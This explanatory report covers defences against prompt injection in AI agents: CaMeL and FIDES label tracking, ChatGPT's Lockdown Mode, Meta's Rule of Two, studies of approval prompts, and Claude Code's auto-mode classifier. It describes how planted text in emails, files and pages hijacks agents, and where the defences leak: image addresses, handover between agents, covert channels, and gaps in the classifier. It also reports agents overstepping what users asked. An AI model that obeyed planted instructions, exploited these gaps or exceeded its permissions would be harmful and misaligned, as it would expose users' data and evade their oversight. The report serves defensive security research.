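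## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking data from source to output

Two designs from 2025 let an assistant use both the estimator's costing sheet and the rival's email but restrict what it may do with the result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES. Both are forms of information-flow control, in which software decides whether data may leave based on its source rather than its content.

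### CaMeL's planner, reader and interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in April 2023, in which the model with tools never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL puts this into practice.

Suppose the estimator asks her assistant to find the delivery date in the steel supplier's latest email and send it to the site manager. The planning model receives her request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the date, looks up the site manager's address in her contacts and sends the date there.

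An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to the second model, which returns a date. Instructions planted in the email may mislead the second model into returning a wrong value, but that model can't call a tool or add a step to the program.

A wrong value, such as a false address for the firm's accountant, can still do damage. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter carries those labels over to anything it computes from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on its contents and labels. A policy could block the firm's books from being sent to any address that came from an untrusted email.

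### The reader rule

Let R(s) be the set of people permitted to read a source s. If the assistant builds a piece of data d from two sources, s₁ and s₂, then

R(d) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂)

The symbol ∩ means that only people in both sets remain. The software may send d only to people in R(d), so if an email has several recipients, all of them must be in R(d).

Suppose the estimator's assistant writes an email listing next month's deliveries and the cost of each. It takes the costs from her costing sheet and the dates from a delivery schedule.

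| | Estimator may read | Site manager may read | Supplier may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costing sheet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email built from both | Yes | Yes | No |

The software lets the assistant send this email to the site manager but not to the supplier. If the assistant had used only the schedule, it could have sent the email to the supplier too.

The software doesn't need to recognise the costs in the text, because the label stays on the data however the model rewords it. This avoids the weakness of Rahman and Kim's output check, which searched requests for a secret but missed it when it was disguised.

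The reader rule limits the effect of planted instructions but doesn't stop the assistant from following them. The assistant could still send the site manager a misleading email, as long as the site manager is allowed to read everything in it.

### Trust labels and hidden text in FIDES

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything built from both kinds is untrusted. It allows a consequential action, such as a bank payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data.

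A developer can require both this rule and the reader rule, or accept either one. If the software requires both, an email goes out only when the assistant's decision is based on trusted data and every recipient may read the contents. If either is enough, the estimator can have the assistant send her costing sheet to a new partner who isn't on the sheet's list of readers. The software allows this because no untrusted text influenced the decision, so she presumably meant to share it.

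FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. An ordinary agent that planned this way would become untrusted after reading an email and could then do little else. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to a tool, or to a second model without tools that summarises the text and stores the summary in another variable.

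Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of the text. It can open the variable, but all its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES also lets the second model give the planner a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the estimator wants a calendar entry only when an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A developer can write a policy that accepts such answers. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

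### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for their adaptive attacks. The next table gives the GPT-4o results. The middle column shows an ordinary agent with label checks but no hidden text. The task figures come from runs without attacks, and the row for all tasks is an average weighted by group size.

| | Undefended agent | Label checks only | FIDES |
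|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace tasks completed (40) | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel tasks completed (20) | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking tasks completed (16) | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack tasks completed (21) | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| All tasks completed (97) | 82% | 41% | 52% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

FIDES stopped every attack but completed only about 50 tasks, compared with 79 for the undefended agent. Hiding untrusted text helped overall, but not on travel tasks, where the policies permitted most actions anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

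The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting them because, for example, the policy allowed the action or the attack only changed some text. They also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, but a company can't know in advance where an attacker will plant text. The labels did help, though. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planner could open hidden text and carry on.

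CaMeL's published figures differ between versions of its paper, so the figures here come from later teams that ran it themselves. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Attackers succeeded in five of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. Sixteen tasks are too few to measure completion rates precisely, but the drop is large.

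Garby and colleagues did not test an undefended agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) did in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it, even though the team had not switched on any data policies. One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, which suggests that AgentDojo's standard attacks have become too easy for the newest models to resist. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that result as evidence that the model is immune to an adaptive attacker.

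CaMeL does well without policies because most attacks need a step that the program doesn't contain. Garby and colleagues found that this was true of 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. In the other 47, a legitimate program already included the tool that the attacker needed, such as one for making payments, so the labels on the data had to stop the attack.

### Counting approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing these designs with an undefended agent is unfair, because companies rarely let one act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. The team, which includes most of the people behind FIDES, therefore counts how many tasks an agent can finish without asking for approval.

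By that measure, FIDES improves usefulness. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, while FIDES finished 50%. Across all the tasks each completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19. This is a good argument for label tracking in a product that already asks for approval often, but not in one like Copilot, which displays images and saves files without asking.

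Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can account for them. It finished 59% of the tasks without needing approval. It can also ask the user to endorse an email, which marks its text as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse it once instead of approving each job.

But each endorsement is riskier than an ordinary approval. If the estimator endorsed the rival's email without noticing the planted text, the software would treat the rival's instructions as trusted for the rest of the task. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people recognise and stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the prompts to future work.

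### Use in products

FIDES is now available as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft announced it on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The toolkit labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or identifying a person. A developer can then specify, for example, that a tool for posting public comments accepts only public data.

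Those levels are less specific than a list of readers. The estimator's costing sheet and delivery schedule would probably both count as private, so the software could not determine from the levels alone that the supplier may read one but not the other.

Google has borrowed part of CaMeL's design for Chrome. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the browser's agent proposes fits the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic examines only metadata about the action, which should make it harder to reach with planted text. But it relies on a model's judgement and doesn't track labels, so it can't offer CaMeL's guarantee.

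### Who writes the labels and policies

Reader labels may be easier to supply than trust labels, because companies already record who can open each file. For email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although someone may have shared the message more widely. Assigning trust labels takes more judgement, since a document on the company's own server may contain text that a stranger wrote.

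If a developer forgets to label a tool in Agent Framework, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public, so it would not guard against planted text or protect secrets in that data. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until someone supplied the labels.

CaMeL's developers write its policies by hand as Python functions. Kolluri and colleagues think FIDES's rules about trust and readers are enough for most practical purposes. A test in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because attacks that planted false data got past CaMeL's normal policies 23.1% of the time. A stricter mode stopped them all, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

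Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check a program against its policies before CaMeL runs it. For example, a security team might require human approval before its agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT converts the program into a model of every path it could take and searches for one that skips the approval. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner, which tries to repair the program. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step, but CaMeLoT only approximates loops, so it can also reject safe plans. People still have to come up with the rules, though CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate them from English into formal logic.

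Policies must also cover every output channel. In the tests of FIDES, the software checked labels before tool calls but treated answers to the user as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer, with no tool call, so those checks would have missed it. A developer can apply the reader rule to images too, by treating an image's address as a message to whoever owns the server. That owner isn't a permitted reader of the estimator's bid, so the software would block any image whose address contained the bid.

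### Plans that depend on what is read

A planner that can't read an email can't plan steps that depend on what the email says. If the estimator asks her assistant to deal with whatever the supplier needs, the right steps depend on the supplier's message. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as this kind, most of them in the banking and Slack groups. In a banking task, for instance, the user may ask the agent to read a bill and pay it.

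CaMeL's planner can write branches for predictable situations, such as one set of steps if the supplier has confirmed a date and another if not, but it can't plan for unforeseen requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. In some cases, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different period, and the program continued without adjusting for the change.

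On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models' plans seem to cover more of what can happen.

Operating a computer through its screen makes planning much harder, because the agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every situation it could foresee, including pop-ups and failed clicks. The resulting programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. It also ran without data policies, because software can't easily tell who will receive the data when the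 effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

Garby and colleagues recovered some of the lost tasks by building Randori, an agent that tracks labels throughout. Before Randori reads anything, its planner can declare a particular piece of data trusted, such as a file the user has told it to follow. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking runs, depending on the model, nearly twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. Without those declarations, its rate fell by about ten percentage points or more on the two models the researchers tested that way.

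Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against Randori. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a payment request. Label tracking can block all such payments or treat the file as trusted, but it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

### Labels that spread

Because the reader rule takes an intersection, each source the assistant adds can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. Suppose the estimator asks for a summary of the tender for the site manager, and the assistant draws on her costing sheet and the rival's email. She and the site manager may read the sheet, and she and the rival may read the email. Only she may read both, so the software won't send the summary to the site manager, even if the assistant used only a greeting from the rival's email.

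FIDES reduces this problem by keeping each text in its own variable, so a text's label applies only to results that use it. Nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced which words in a model's answer, so FIDES gives the whole answer the combined label of everything the model read. Costa and colleagues mention a possible remedy: identify the sources that mattered and have the model rewrite the answer from those alone.

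In Agent Framework, if the main model reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. Someone can override a refusal, but then the protection depends on that person's judgement. Prudentia has no option to release a private document for general use. Whether the document should be shared depends on the recipient and the occasion, so Prudentia asks about each message.

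### Leaks that labels miss

FIDES doesn't close the covert channels that Lampson described, such as a tool call that reveals something about the bid merely by happening. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that protected data won't flow directly into an output. Their guarantee excludes anything an observer could infer from the order or timing of tool calls or the size of network messages.

CaMeL is designed to track some of these indirect leaks, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in its interpreter. It can lose a label when the information is revealed by which branch of a program ran, and its system for retrying failed programs works outside the label checks. They wrote Randori in their own small programming language and gave a machine-checkable proof that labels in that language cover such indirect flows. The proof does not rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish, and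 any data the planner has declared trusted bypasses the trust checks.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that if an agent includes untrusted text in its request, the receiving agent treats that text as if its user had written it. Tenable had exploited a similar handover between ChatGPT's two models. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the multi-agent test worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped them by sending untrusted data separately from the request and keeping its labels attached. This reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

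Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker guarantee for FIDES. The stronger one would rule out leaks through the choice of action, but once the assistant had read something private, the software would have to block nearly every call that an outsider could observe. The estimator's assistant, for example, could no longer look up the price of steel on a supplier's website after opening her costing sheet.

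## What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode takes away from users

The estimator can already turn on a similar restriction in ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on 13 February 2026. It stops the assistant from making live web requests, whether or not the assistant has read anything private. It needs no labels or policies because it turns off whole features. OpenAI had to decide which outputs its customers could do without, so the mode is a good case for examining what users lose when output is limited.

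### What the mode switches off

The table follows OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature. The last column shows the output channel that each restriction closes.

| Feature | With the mode on | Channel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Requests to live websites |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Image addresses |
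| Deep Research, including shopping research | Off | Page visits during research |
| Agent mode | Off | Visits to websites and actions on them |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users can't give the code network access | Requests made by programs |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Requests for outside files |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Tool calls to other services |

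In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. Planted text can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored page and make it give a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges this and doesn't guarantee that data can't leave. Check Point's pop-up leak in September showed why OpenAI makes no such guarantee.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The help page doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI launched on 9 July, so it is unclear how the mode affects that agent.

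OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people didn't need it. At first it was available only on plans for companies, schools and healthcare providers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all logged-in users could turn it on from 4 June. Users can turn it off for a single chat.

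The rules for apps have become less clear. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that personal accounts could still use apps that worked from synced copies of data. The current help page doesn't mention that exception for personal accounts, and users can't tell from it exactly which apps will run.

In workspaces that a company manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. That would rule out an app that posts to a public page but might allow one that adds a row to a private spreadsheet. Operators have to make the same check before adding a site to an allowlist.

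### "Elevated Risk" labels

When it announced Lockdown Mode, OpenAI also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a few features that use the network. The label doesn't restrict anything. In Codex, for example, it appears on the screen where a developer gives the agent internet access, next to an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The developer can allow every site or only those on an allowlist.

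OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It hasn't said how low the risk must be, so a missing label could mean either that a feature never carried much risk or that OpenAI now considers the risk acceptable.

### Comparing a contract with today's prices

Suppose the estimator's firm has a contract that fixes the price of its steel at £800 a tonne, and she wants to know whether that is still a good price. She has a paid personal ChatGPT account connected to her mailbox and file storage.

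| Step | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Provide the contract | ChatGPT finds it in her files | She uploads it |
| Find the price terms | Works | Works |
| Look up current prices | Live search | Stored pages, possibly old or missing |
| Get a supplier's price spreadsheet | ChatGPT downloads it | She downloads and uploads it |
| Calculate the difference | Works | Works |
| Email the result to the site manager | ChatGPT drafts it and she presses send | She copies it into an email |

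The help page doesn't list sending email among the blocked actions, but the mode seems unlikely to allow it on a personal account.

Most of these changes take her an extra minute or two, but the change to the price lookup can make the answer wrong. If the stored page is three weeks old and gives £790, ChatGPT will report that she is overpaying by £10 a tonne. If today's price is £815, the contract is saving her £15 a tonne, and she should leave it as it is.

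She can avoid this by looking up the price herself and pasting it in. That is easy for one material, but for a tender with 60 she would be doing most of the job she wanted the assistant to do.

She could also split the task between two chats. She turns the mode off in the first and asks only for current prices, then pastes them into a second chat that has the contract and the mode on. The first chat must not have access to her private data, so it can have no connected apps and no memory. Lockdown Mode doesn't turn memory off, but she can use ChatGPT's Temporary Chat to avoid it. The prices could still be false if someone had planted text on a page, but no chat would have both her contract and live access to the web.

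### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this way of dividing a task into a general rule. It lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state (for example, by deleting a file or making a booking) or communicates externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these three in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

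The rule adapts Willison's lethal trifecta, but C is broader than his third condition because it covers damage as well as theft. The estimator's first chat has A and C, and her second has A and B. Lockdown Mode mostly removes C. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For instance, an agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The order matters because text the agent read on the web stays in its prompt.

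The rule leaves open which property to give up. For an email assistant, Meta describes three choices: read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. As with the lethal trifecta, C, which covers sending, is usually the easiest to restrict, and OpenAI restricts it in Lockdown Mode.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as "safe". An agent that can do both may cause harm even if it has no private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

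One of the rule's authors replied that B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label to "lower risk", and the author described the rule as a minimum standard that doesn't make an agent secure by itself.

This answers the objection, but it makes B harder to judge. If an agent can post on the firm's public account, a planted instruction could make it embarrass the firm without accessing any private files. That account is presumably a sensitive system under Meta's definition, so the agent has all three properties, but a developer who thought of B as "private data" would count only two.

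### Asking the user instead

Many useful tasks need all three properties, so developers usually keep every feature and ask the user to approve risky steps. Since 18 June, for example, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks before every use of a connected app, before any change, or only before important changes. Meta warns that users may approve such requests without checking them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve something they shouldn't. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent build a file from the raw invoices, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

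The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
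| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better prompts clearly help, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. They also take longer. Approving 40 emails to suppliers would take the estimator about 11 minutes with the short prompt and about 22 with the last one. By these figures, even with the last prompt she would let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe emails. She may miss a larger share in real use, because half the requests in this study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request have less reason to look for one.

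*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

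A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions it should not have taken. People apparently prefer to decide later, which means they have to decide while they are busy with something else.

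Studies of people who already use agents have had similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically. Neither sample represents users in general, and the second includes only cases where something went wrong.

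### Anthropic replaces the prompt with a classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require the user's approval before changing a file or running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and in October Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would follow.

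One of its reasons was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Stronger evidence is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

The stronger evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in any of these studies.

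Only six testers rejected a command that auto mode would have allowed. If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Human review would have added about half a percentage point of protection while interrupting the user at every command. The testers might have been more careful with their own files than they were in the test environment.

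Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can block an agent's tool calls. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls from staff use, 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

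| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By adding the second stage, Anthropic spared users 81 unnecessary blocks in every 1,000 harmless actions, but the classifier missed 39 more of every 1,000 attempts to send data out. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7% on a different set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to find its weaknesses.

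In another test, all 720 attacks failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' training accounts for nearly all of that result.

Auto mode checks what the agent does, like an output limit, but it depends on a model to classify correctly, like an input filter. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, but this works only when the classifier detects that it is happening. Willison reports that in a few of Rehberger's test runs in August, auto mode let a harmful program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live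 systems themselves.

A sandbox can also reduce the number of permission prompts users see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the software automatically approves actions that stay inside the sandbox. Someone first has to configure the sandbox's boundary correctly.

### How much usefulness people lose

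OpenAI's announcement and help page don't include how many people use Lockdown Mode, what share of tasks fail with it on, or the results of any user study. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as writing that "the tradeoff is worthwhile" for people at higher risk. This is an opinion, though a plausible one for an executive whose email would be valuable to attackers.

Anthropic has published more. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which is a real measure of friction, though a block usually causes little disruption because Claude tries another way. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't show that fewer interruptions caused the difference, because people who adopt a new mode early may write more code anyway.

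The benchmarks for FIDES and CaMeL measure how many tasks each defense prevents, but they use standard exercises rather than the work people bring to a product. OpenAI could collect better evidence by recording when users turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat. Each time, someone who wanted the protection has decided to do a task without it. Counting these decisions by the feature the user needed would show which restriction hinders people the most.
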